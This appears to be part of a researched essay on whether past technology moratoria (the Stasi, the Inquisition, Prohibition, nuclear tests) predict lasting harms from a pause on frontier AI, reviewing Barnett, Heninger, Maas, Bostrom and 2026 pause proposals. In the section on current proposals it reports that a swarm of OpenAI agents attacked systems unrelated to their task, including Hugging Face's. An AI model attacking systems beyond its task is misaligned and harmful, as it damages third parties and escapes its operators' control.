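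Norms can also spread far beyond the abuse that produced them. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Opponents often cite the Tuskegee study, although its doctors deceived their subjects and a challenge trial requires informed consent. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first Covid-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts also points out that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but hardly ever for refusing something useful.

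Repealing a ban does not change this incentive or scientists' fear of losing their colleagues' respect. Geoengineering research revived when a prominent scientist was willing to discuss it in public, with no change in the law. A government that wants to revive a halted technology may need such a scientist as well as a repeal, and one will be hard to find if the halt has led a whole profession to see the subject as disreputable.

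## Does enforcing a ban harm society after the ban ends?

Most of the halts described so far needed little policing. Governments could stop virologists by withholding grants, and nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret. In arguing against an indefinite pause on AI, Barnett assumes that AI will be different because many people will eventually be able to develop it in private. He thinks governments could then maintain a ban only by watching their citizens closely, and that the damage from this could outlast the ban.

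### Barnett's argument

The argument starts from the falling cost of training AI. Barnett took an estimate of how much computing the human brain does and inferred that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and better algorithms reduce the amount a developer needs. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months.

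An international ban on making computer hardware would raise the price of computing, but not for long if these trends continue. Barnett considers an increase of 1,000 per cent, which makes computing 11 times as expensive. The price has to halve about 3.5 times to cancel that, which takes just under nine years at one halving every two and a half years, close to the decade he suggests. If algorithms also keep improving at the nine-month rate, the cost of training halves about 1.7 times a year, and the ban's effect on that cost disappears in two years.

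Governments would therefore have to stop research on algorithms too. Much of it consists of small experiments and freely published papers, so Barnett expects stopping it to require an unprecedented monitoring system and police powers over what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

The ban would also have to hold everywhere. Governments share a strong interest in eliminating tax havens but have never managed it, because each haven gains by attracting other countries' capital. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, possibly after wars against countries that refused to join. To illustrate, he quotes a scenario by Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers review the feed when software detects suspicious activity.

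The last step in Barnett's argument is that the regime enforcing the ban creates distrust and corruption that persist after governments allow AI again. As evidence, Barnett cites East Germans, who are still much more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after communist rule ended.

Barnett is unsure that a long pause would need a police state, and he would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. But falling costs might instead end the ban, because governments that found enforcement too intrusive could let people break the rules, as they do with many laws. In that case, there would be no police state to affect society after the ban.

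### Informers in East Germany

The best evidence on whether surveillance has lasting effects comes from the Stasi, the East German secret police. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. People it suspected of disloyalty could lose a promotion, a job or a university place, and their relatives often got into trouble too.

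*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines whether people who had lived among more Stasi informers were less trusting after Germany reunified in 1990. It compares neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of a district border. These counties had similar economies and the same laws, since the country's 15 districts had no power to make laws. But they often had different numbers of informers, because the Stasi's district offices chose their own methods and some recruited many more informers than others. Comparing counties without regard to these borders could be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the state.

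The study compares such pairs of counties. One county might still have had more informers than its neighbour for a local reason, such as an active opposition. To remove these differences, the economists predicted each county's informer numbers from the average in the rest of its district and used the predictions instead of the actual numbers. They classified people by where they had lived in 1989, so moving later did not change a person's classification.

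The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people. The table gives the estimated effects of an increase of 14 per 10,000, or one standard deviation (a measure of how much counties typically differed).

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers, in 2003 and 2008 | Down 0.1 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote in elections | Down 4.5 percentage points |
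| Share of time spent unemployed | Up 1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | Down 1.6 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | Down €84, or about 5 per cent |

The effect on trust is small for any one person, enough to move somebody from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. But it was still there 13 to 18 years after the Stasi closed, and the loss of income matched the usual loss from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. Trust and political involvement fell before incomes did, which fits the idea that distrust caused some of the economic harm.

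The heavily watched counties might have been different before the surveillance began. Lichter and colleagues checked this with records from the 1920s and 1930s on religion, voting, unemployment and occupations, and found no significant differences within the pairs. But the check used only 102 observations, and its margins of error were mostly around 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations either way, so it could easily have missed a modest earlier difference.

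The study also compares counties with more surveillance to counties with less, because every county had informers. If each informer did the same harm, going from none to the average number would lower trust by about 0.27 standard deviations, but this estimate extrapolates beyond the data.

The Stasi also relied on people informing on their acquaintances, and people who learn that a colleague has been reporting on them have reason to trust others less. Inspections of data centres would not give them that reason, but a pause that depended on researchers denouncing colleagues for forbidden experiments would be much closer to the East German case.

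### How similar were East and West?

Barnett compares East and West Germany and assumes that their political cultures differed little before the division. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that they already differed a good deal. The border the Allies agreed on in 1944 followed existing state and provincial boundaries, so it separated regions with different histories. In the national election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 40.6 per cent of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany and 25.4 per cent in those that became West Germany. The future East also had more industrial workers, fewer self-employed people and lower church attendance. Many of these differences appear even close to the later border.

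About a fifth of East Germans left for the West between 1945 and 1961, when East Germany built the Berlin Wall. They were better educated than the West Germans they joined, more often self-employed or in white-collar jobs, and probably less sympathetic to communism than the people who stayed. Around half a million people moved the other way, some of them committed communists. The East also started out poorer, because the Soviet Union had dismantled many of its factories and taken much larger reparations.

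These findings weaken Barnett's comparison much more than the Stasi study. Strong support for socialist parties in the East after 1990 may partly reflect a voting pattern that already existed in 1924, and people who disliked socialism had been more likely to leave. But Lichter's team compared East Germans with one another, so differences between East and West cannot explain their results. The departures before 1961 would affect those results only if neighbouring counties had lost different kinds of people, in a pattern that matched the number of informers two decades later.

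Becker and colleagues still think that communism had lasting effects, but that many studies exaggerate them. In the research they review, East Germans' trust in institutions has converged with that of West Germans since reunification, but their trust in other people remains lower and shows no sign of catching up. Part of that gap may predate communism, since people in the East already took less part in church life before the First World War. The East as a whole regained trust in institutions within a couple of decades, which is more hopeful than Barnett's account, although people in the most heavily watched counties were still less interested in politics.

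### The Spanish Inquisition

A much older system of surveillance may also have had lasting effects. The Spanish Inquisition tried people for heresy and other religious offences from 1478 to 1834, and its cases began with secret denunciations, often by relatives or acquaintances. In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) collected records of 67,521 trials, about half of the estimated total. For each Spanish municipality, they calculated the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one resident. They compared this share with modern incomes, schooling and survey answers.

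Places with more persecution are poorer, more religious, less educated and less trusting today. Median income is €19,450 a year in places with no recorded trials and below €18,000 in the most persecuted places. A one-standard-deviation increase in persecution is associated with €330 less annual income per person and trust that is 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations lower.

The income figures are estimated from satellite images of lights at night, because official figures leave out most small towns and because Spaniards evade a lot of income tax. Estimates based on tax returns agree in direction but are less precise. Trust data exist for only 1,150 of the country's 8,122 municipalities.

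Drelichman and colleagues argue that the Inquisition did not favor places that were already poor and distrustful. It financed itself from fines and confiscated property, so it had reason to prefer rich towns. In Castile, it was five times as active in municipalities that had a hospital, a sign of local wealth that in most cases dated from the early sixteenth century. After the economists accounted for hospitals, two-thirds of the association between the Inquisition's activity and income remained. They acknowledge that they cannot prove strict causation.

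If research on the Spanish Inquisition is right, enforcement can affect a society for almost two centuries after it stops. But the Inquisition operated for more than 350 years and policed speech, reading and family customs, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a ban that lasts a few decades and covers one technology.

### The statistical objection

The economist Morgan Kelly has argued since 2019 that studies of historical persistence find effects too easily. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, give two reasons. Many variables change gradually across a region, so two unrelated ones may both rise from north to south and seem connected. Neighbouring towns also resemble one another, so a thousand towns provide much less information than a thousand independent cases, and researchers who ignore this will be too confident in their results.

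Conley and Kelly demonstrated the second problem with imaginary data. They scattered 250 towns across a square and gave each town two values. Each value was similar among neighbouring towns, but the two values were unrelated. A test that treats the towns as independent should find a significant relationship between the two values about 5 per cent of the time, but it found one 38 per cent of the time.

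Conley and Kelly re-examined a leading result from each of 30 persistence studies in prominent journals. After they allowed for broad geographical patterns and for similarities between neighbouring places, only two results were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent. They stress that the other effects may be real, but that the data are too weak to tell.

Drelichman's team had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism, which they thought exaggerated the problem. They adjusted for similarity between nearby places, using a version of a method that Conley himself devised in 1999. Their results for income and trust remained significant at the 1 per cent level, though the result for education was weaker. In the 2024 simulations, a similar adjustment reduced false findings but still left too many when neighbouring places were very alike. The Inquisition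 results have therefore passed a reasonable test but have not passed the stricter one that came later.

In *Persistence*, a survey of the literature, Voth questions the recent critiques and concludes that persistence is real, though he accepts that wrong attributions and selective reporting are common. He co-wrote the Inquisition study, so he is not a neutral judge. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) warn that an extreme form of similarity between places can produce spurious results, and they provide programs to test and correct for it. Both sides now accept that the danger exists, but they disagree about how many published findings it undermines.

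Critics have also questioned how researchers code old documents. Joseph Francis used large language models to recode the sources behind a study by Voigtländer and Voth, which linked medieval massacres of Jews to antisemitism in the same German towns in the 1920s and 1930s, and he argued that the results were fragile. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) reply that their conclusions hold even with his coding.

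The geographical objection applies less to the Stasi study, because comparing neighbours cancels out most broad regional patterns. But the study has far fewer independent cases than people or counties, because the differences in spying come from decisions in 14 districts (it leaves out East Berlin). Lichter's team report that their findings hold under other ways of calculating the uncertainty.

The German evidence makes it likely that dense surveillance by informers lowers trust for at least a couple of decades. The Spanish evidence that such effects can last for centuries is much weaker.

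### Long halts without a police state

Barnett's prediction that a long pause would need this kind of surveillance is harder to test. Heninger, replying for AI Impacts, argued that many technologies have stalled for decades under ordinary institutions. His examples include American nuclear power, solar geoengineering, human challenge trials for vaccines, and the genetic modification of children. Governments also dropped plans to use nuclear explosions for construction and spacecraft propulsion. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them.

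Heninger also questions whether research moves to countries with looser rules. Most of an industry's innovation happens in clusters in one or a few cities. These clusters depend on capital, skilled people and the prospect of profit, and when regulation destroys one, it usually does not reappear elsewhere. Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but he notes that their vaccines were less effective. He thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping an existing one from spreading, because anyone copying it knows that it works.

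These cases are a fair test of Barnett's argument only if the technologies were about as cheap, easy to hide and profitable as he expects AI to become. The table gives a rough assessment, with alcohol added for contrast.

| Technology | Could a small group afford it? | Could they hide it? | Could they profit from breaking the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | No | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Partly, for a time | There is no legal market |
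| Solar geoengineering | Only on a small scale | Only on a small scale | Hardly, since any cooling is shared by everyone |
| Human challenge trials | Yes | Possibly | Only if regulators accept the results |
| Editing embryos to make children | Probably | For a time | Yes, from prospective parents |
| Alcohol | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of Heninger's examples fail at least one of these conditions. Ordinary rules were enough to stop nuclear construction because a power station is expensive, immobile and useless without permission to run it. Embryo editing comes closest to what Barnett has in mind, but the rule against producing edited children has not yet faced much pressure.

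Barnett's argument also has a weak point, because his rates of progress come from years when nobody was trying to stop AI. Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries. If algorithms stopped improving altogether, the elevenfold price increase would last nearly nine years instead of two. If the ban also slowed hardware progress so that the price of computing power halved only once every ten years, it would last about 35 years. Heninger adds that only a few companies can make the most advanced equipment, which is why most proposals for a pause focus on chips. He also notes that the United States often enforces its laws abroad. For example, it put the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried on trial although he had moved himself and his company to the Bahamas.

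Heninger and Barnett disagree less about pauses of a few decades than their conclusions suggest. Heninger reports that Barnett thinks existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause by gradually tightening regulation, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more dramatic. Heninger doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years, because each generation has to persuade the next that an institution is worth keeping. If only fear sustains the police state, even the ruling elite may stop defending it.

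The case for expecting a police state is strongest if a ban lasts longer than advanced AI stays expensive. How long it stays expensive depends mainly on how much progress continues under the ban, which can't be determined from historical cases.

### Harms that ended with the ban

A ban can also do harm without intensive surveillance, because people evade it. American Prohibition is the best-known example. Alcohol was cheap to make, easy to hide and profitable to sell, so it fits Barnett's assumptions much better than nuclear power does. Yet the government enforced the ban patchily rather than building a police state, and many people broke it.

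Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated drinking from deaths, arrests and mental health records in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991). Consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-ban level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. It stayed about the same just after the ban ended and took about another decade to return to its pre-ban level. Smugglers and illegal producers evidently rebuilt much of the market during the ban, but the ban did reduce drinking. The slow recovery afterwards may be partly an after-effect of the ban, though the Depression also left people with less to spend.

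Violence is the harm people most often associate with Prohibition. The recorded murder rate rose from about 7 per 100,000 people in 1920 to almost 10 in 1933, then fell to about 6 by 1940. These figures suggest that the harm ended with the ban, but the early ones are unreliable because some states did not report deaths to the national system until the 1930s. Comparing states gives better evidence, since many had banned alcohol before 1920, at different times. Emily Owens did this in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?* (2011) and found that murder rates did not rise when states banned alcohol. She attributed the national trend mainly to changes in the population. Gangs did kill people over alcohol, but it is unclear how much these killings added to the total.

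Harsher enforcement seems to have caused more violence in Ming China. The dynasty had forbidden private overseas trade since the fourteenth century, but officials often tolerated smuggling. When they began to suppress it rigorously around 1550, pirate attacks along the coast rose sharply. Many of the pirates were Chinese, including merchants who had lost their trade.

James Kung and Chicheng Ma studied this episode in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (2014). If suppressing trade drove people into piracy, attacks should have risen most where there was most trade to lose. Kung and Ma used suitability for producing silk, a valuable export, as a measure of this, and found that the increase in attacks was 1.3 times greater in the coastal areas that were more suitable. In 1567 the government legalised private trade through a port in Fujian, and piracy declined. The army had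 also been defeating the pirates in the years just before, so legal trade may not deserve all the credit. Either way, the surge of violence did not long outlast the strict enforcement. (This ban on private trade was separate from the decision to end the state's treasure fleets, which Heninger mentions as an example of a technology that a government abandoned.)

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 did much less damage. At the end of March, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it four weeks later after making changes. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by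 about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also increased their use of tools for getting around internet blocks, such as Tor.

Programmers' output recovered while Italy was still blocking ChatGPT, so the harm ended before the ban did. A later version of the research, with more than 36,000 users, makes the loss itself less certain. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Nobody has shown that Italians kept using tools to evade the block once they no longer needed them. The episode shows how quickly people get around a national block when the service is still running abroad, but a worldwide halt to development would leave them with no newer service to reach.

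### Harms that lasted longer

Prohibition left the American government with powers that it kept after the ban ended in 1933. In 1925 the Supreme Court upheld the search of a bootlegger's car without a warrant, and under that ruling police can still search a car if they have good reason to think it contains evidence of a crime. In 1928 the court allowed federal agents to tap a bootlegger's telephone without a warrant, and that ruling stood until 1967. Congress set up the Federal Bureau of Prisons in 1930, partly because people convicted under the alcohol laws had overcrowded the existing prisons. That year a senior Prohibition official, Harry Anslinger, took charge of a new federal narcotics bureau, which he ran until 1962.

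These legal and institutional changes are well documented, but it is harder to say what would have happened without Prohibition. Cars and telephones were spreading quickly, and some other crime would probably have brought similar cases to court. The narcotics laws were also older than Prohibition. The ban may have introduced these powers sooner and made them broader without being their only cause. Still, they are a clearer example of a lasting effect than anything in the crime statistics. A few years of difficult enforcement, without a police state, were enough to create precedents that applied to everybody.

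Evasion of Prohibition may also have weakened Americans' respect for the law. A federal commission reported in 1931 that people were widely breaking the alcohol laws, although it still opposed repeal. But regular national opinion polls began only in the mid-1930s, so nobody can compare attitudes before and after the ban. Criminal gangs that had grown rich from alcohol moved into gambling, drugs and extortion. This is a plausible after-effect of the ban, but nobody has measured it well.

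The Soviet biological weapons programme damaged trust between governments. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which forbids countries to develop or stockpile such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in it, many for an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, but President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

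Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that year to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the other two. The resulting suspicion has lasted for more than three decades, though it is not strictly an after-effect because the convention is still in force.

The convention has no inspectors, so this harm did not come from excessive enforcement. Member states could do little more than complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections they could not check. Barnett is right that intrusive surveillance can damage trust among citizens, but governments may also come to distrust each other when nobody can check whether a ban is being followed.

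## How far do past moratoria predict the effects of a pause on AI?

Historians know most about the technology moratoria that people fought over. They have little to write about when a moratorium ended on time and had no lasting effects, and even less when one was proposed but never adopted. Suppose governments had imposed 100 moratoria and 20 of them overran by years. If historians had documented 80 per cent of the overruns but only 20 per cent of the others, they would know of 16 of each and would conclude that half of all moratoria overrun, when the true figure is one in five.

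The well-documented cases are also few. Of thirteen well-known moratoria, four met their stated term or lifting condition and the activity then resumed. Even if those thirteen were a random sample, the true share among all moratoria could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 61 per cent.

Past moratoria also differ greatly from one another. One government paused a single vaccine for ten days, while whalers have faced a worldwide halt for forty years. Withholding grants was enough to stop virologists, whereas enforcing Prohibition required police. An average over such cases means little. It is more useful to compare each possible after-effect of an AI pause with past halts that shared the feature that would produce it. The relevant halts will differ between after-effects. Halts to nuclear construction, for example, are a reasonable guide to lost skills but not to the use of informers.

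### Maas's survey of restraint

Matthijs Maas tried to correct for the missing cases in his Verfassungsblog article by collecting technologies that people delayed or dropped for any reason, not only because of a law. The choice of cases makes a large difference. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and they gave up most of them. Looking only at the countries that have nuclear weapons leaves out the abandoned programmes and makes it seem that restraint always fails.

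The delays he describes have very different causes. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. American drivers turned away from electric cars early in the twentieth century partly because they saw petrol cars as more masculine. Early funding for AI systems built on explicit rules may have held back neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades. Governments deliberately abandoned other projects, including radiological weapons, a Soviet computer network, and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

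A broad search like Maas's finds more cases but makes each one harder to classify. Maas includes Project West Ford, an American plan to put a belt of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The needles went into orbit in 1963, and the project lost its purpose once communications satellites worked better. Whether this counts as restraint is debatable, and Maas admits that motives are often hard to separate.

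Maas's most useful observation for predicting what would happen with AI is that many abandoned technologies needed long development with an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable to sell along the way. Often a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. In 2022, Maas found these features absent or weaker in AI, and AI companies now have a great deal to sell. He still thinks restraint is worth studying as a backup, and suggests that lawyers could influence where investment in hardware goes.

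### What people are proposing

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and industry figures called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), but the laboratories did not pause and governments did not impose one.

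In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 letter, published a second statement. It called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agreed it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The 2015 summit on gene editing had set much the same two conditions for producing edited children.

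Some heads of AI companies now want to slow down without stopping. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had argued in an earlier essay that even a substantial slowdown was untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. By September he was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

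His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. But it proposes a law requiring companies to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and a qualified agency could extend it.

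Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January and will wait 14 days before using new frontier models for research on greater capabilities. Amodei calls these steps experiments and says no security incident prompted the delay. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that OpenAI has also taken steps to slow its development of advanced models, but that both companies have kept releasing new ones. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI better, but he did not say where the first limit should be (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

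Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats have since won both chambers, but President Trump opposes broad limits. He told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

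In light of earlier moratoria, the bill's condition for ending the pause and its very broad definition of what is banned both look risky. The pause would last until the department is fully staffed and has written its rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A similar condition stopped federal funding of IVF research for over a decade, because officials let the board that had to approve projects lapse. A future president could prolong the AI pause by leaving posts empty. The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Casar says nobody will lose ChatGPT, but officials and companies could argue for years about which existing models fall under the ban.

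The most detailed plan for a long halt, which its backers call a hardwired pause, appeared in early October 2026 in a working paper by more than two dozen researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, describes a "temporary but durable stop" of perhaps ten years in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus).

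### Three ways to pause

Nick Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence compares pauses according to who imposes them. In the mildest, the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no regulator, and it ends when a rival catches up, unless the danger is clear enough that the rival agrees to stop too. But the lead may be short. Bostrom puts it at a few months and says it is unclear which company is ahead.

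Anthropic's postponed training run roughly fits this description. Its effect on trust depends on whether outsiders believe it happened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The post accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic decides when the delay ends. The vaccine suspensions of 2021 suggest that this kind of caution reassures people who already trust an institution but not those who distrust it. Embedded evaluators could help if sceptics trust them.

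A voluntary delay can also last longer than planned. Virologists promised a 60-day pause in 2012, but it lasted a year. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if security has not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A long extension is unlikely because Anthropic now has public shareholders and its competitors are still training models.

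A government moratorium can last longer because it also binds competitors. Bostrom expects it to create more bureaucracy, and worries that an exemption for national security would move the work into the military, where fewer people could see it. A small group might then use AI to seize power. A government could instead allow advanced AI once it met a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the standard would be hard to write precisely enough. The Sanders-Casar bill would start with a pause and then require federal approval of each advanced system.

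An international ban that covered military projects would close the national security loophole. But strict enforcement would remove the competitors who might push to end the ban, and the work would continue in the least cooperative countries if enforcement were loose. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China stop large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest computing centres are idle.

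The 1958 nuclear test moratorium is the nearest precedent for an agreement among a few rival powers to pause AI. It collapsed without agreed inspections. The 1963 test ban treaty covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance, so inspectors were not essential. An AI agreement would need inspectors or some other reliable way to check what data centres are doing.

### Bostrom's fourteen warnings

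Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. The table groups them by what they would affect and gives the most comparable evidence from earlier halts.

| Possible harm | What it would affect | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, and people refuse a later one | Trust | Mixed. Kennedy ruled out another uninspected test moratorium after 1961, but signed a treaty in 1963 |
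| Governments ignore the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility | Trust | Weak. Many early fears about recombinant DNA faded, with no visible fall in confidence in scientists |
| A recession makes people pessimistic and hostile to other groups | Trust | None. Earlier halts were too small to cause a recession |
| Countries cheat, or accuse one another of cheating | Trust between governments | Strong. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme under a ban |
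| The campaign makes governments compete harder over AI | Trust between governments | No close case |
| Campaigners turn to extremism, and opinion polarises | Norms | Weak. Gain-of-function research became a political target, but mainly because of Covid-19 |
| Rules produce paperwork instead of safety | Institutions | Mixed. One committee went on to review gene therapy, while a missing board blocked IVF research |
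| Companies and officials unite against safety researchers | Institutions | No close case |
| Work moves into the military | Institutions | No close case |
| Enforcement creates a lasting system of control | Institutions and respect for law | Moderate. Prohibition left the police with wider powers of search |
| Work moves abroad or underground | Skills and respect for law | Strong. Companies moved GM crop research out of Europe, and smugglers supplied American drinkers |
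| Inputs improve during the halt, and AI leaps forward afterwards | Speed of later progress | Weak. Only the land speed record came close |
| The pause becomes permanent | Length of the halt | Strong. Switzerland has extended its ban on GM crops five times |
| Existing dangers last longer because better AI arrives later | Cost of delay | Strong in one case. Japan's HPV suspension will probably lead to thousands of extra cancers |

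The length of the list does not show how great the danger is, because Bostrom gives no probabilities and some of the harms exclude one another. A pause that ends too soon, for example, cannot also become permanent. The last row is a harm from the delay itself, not an after-effect. Campaigning alone could cause four of the harms (lost credibility, fiercer rivalry between countries, extremism, and a backlash against safety researchers), so a better-designed pause would not prevent them.

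The 2023 letter gives some evidence about lost credibility, since its warnings evidently did not stop people from taking later ones seriously. Governments ignored the letter and the signatories' worst fears did not come true, yet their cause recovered. In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, although the Hugging Face attack probably did more to bring this about than the letter did.

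Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, a six-month halt in 2023 might have been the kind of premature pause described in Bostrom's first warning, and the companies might have found it harder to ask for restraint in 2026. Nobody can check this, since the halt never took place.

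Recent events also offer some evidence on rivalry, mainly that it makes a pause harder to start. Within days of Amodei's first essay, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America had to stay ahead of China, and Xi Jinping promoted a Chinese-led AI network for developing countries (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The two governments were competing over AI long before anyone called for a pause, so the call can hardly have created their rivalry. They have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

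The worry about work moving abroad deserves more weight for AI than the history of other industries suggests. Heninger noted that industrial clusters that regulation destroys rarely reappear elsewhere, but China already has strong AI companies, so nobody would have to build a cluster from nothing.

### How AI differs from the halted technologies

An important similarity between frontier AI and nuclear power is that both need equipment that is very hard to make or hide. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday base their case for the hardwired pause on this in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm. Somebody training a small model on one computer might escape detection, but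 a model well beyond today's best would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and their owner would have to persuade everyone that the chips were being used for something else.

Matthew Barnett fears that a long pause would need a police state. The best available reply is that inspectors would watch factories, shipments and large data centres. Most people would never meet them, so a pause enforced this way could do without informers like the Stasi's.

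The reply gets weaker as training takes less computing. Suppose a forbidden model initially needs 300,000 chips. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, the rate Barnett cited for image recognition, the same model would need only about 30 chips after ten years, few enough to hide in an office. If the halving takes three years, because a pause drives away money and researchers, the model would still need about 30,000 chips, which inspectors might well find. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that how long a pause can last depends on this rate. A government that began by controlling chip factories could therefore eventually have to choose between watching researchers and letting the ban fail.

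A pause on training AI models would also probably destroy less know-how than an equally long pause on building reactors, because trained models are software. A reactor design is of little use without welders and pump makers who have practised recently, whereas anyone with the right chips can run an exact copy of a trained model decades later. Training a frontier model still takes tacit knowledge, which would fade if the teams dispersed. But developers already use existing models for part of the work of building new ones, and those models can be stored without losing their abilities. This would make it easier to restart training after a pause. It would also make a secret restart easier, because a thief who copied a model would have much of what the original developer had.

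Commercial and military rivalry would probably make an AI pause shorter than the Swiss or whaling moratoria. Few countries cared enough about whale meat to pressure the majority, but the United States and China both see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Like the oil companies whose rigs were idled in 2010, AI developers could say exactly what they were losing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Such conditional support could help start a pause, but it could disappear after the first credible report of cheating.

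More than a billion people use AI, and how strongly they would oppose a pause depends on what it stops. Under the Sanders-Casar bill and the hardwired pause, people could keep using at least most existing models. They would lose only better models that nobody had yet trained, just as Swiss shoppers never missed GM crops that nobody had grown. A pause could also create businesses that benefit from it. Today a chip built around one model loses its value when the next model appears, but such chips would become a good investment if there were no new models. The makers of these chips would then have a reason to oppose ending the pause, as do Swiss farmers who sell their produce as GM-free.

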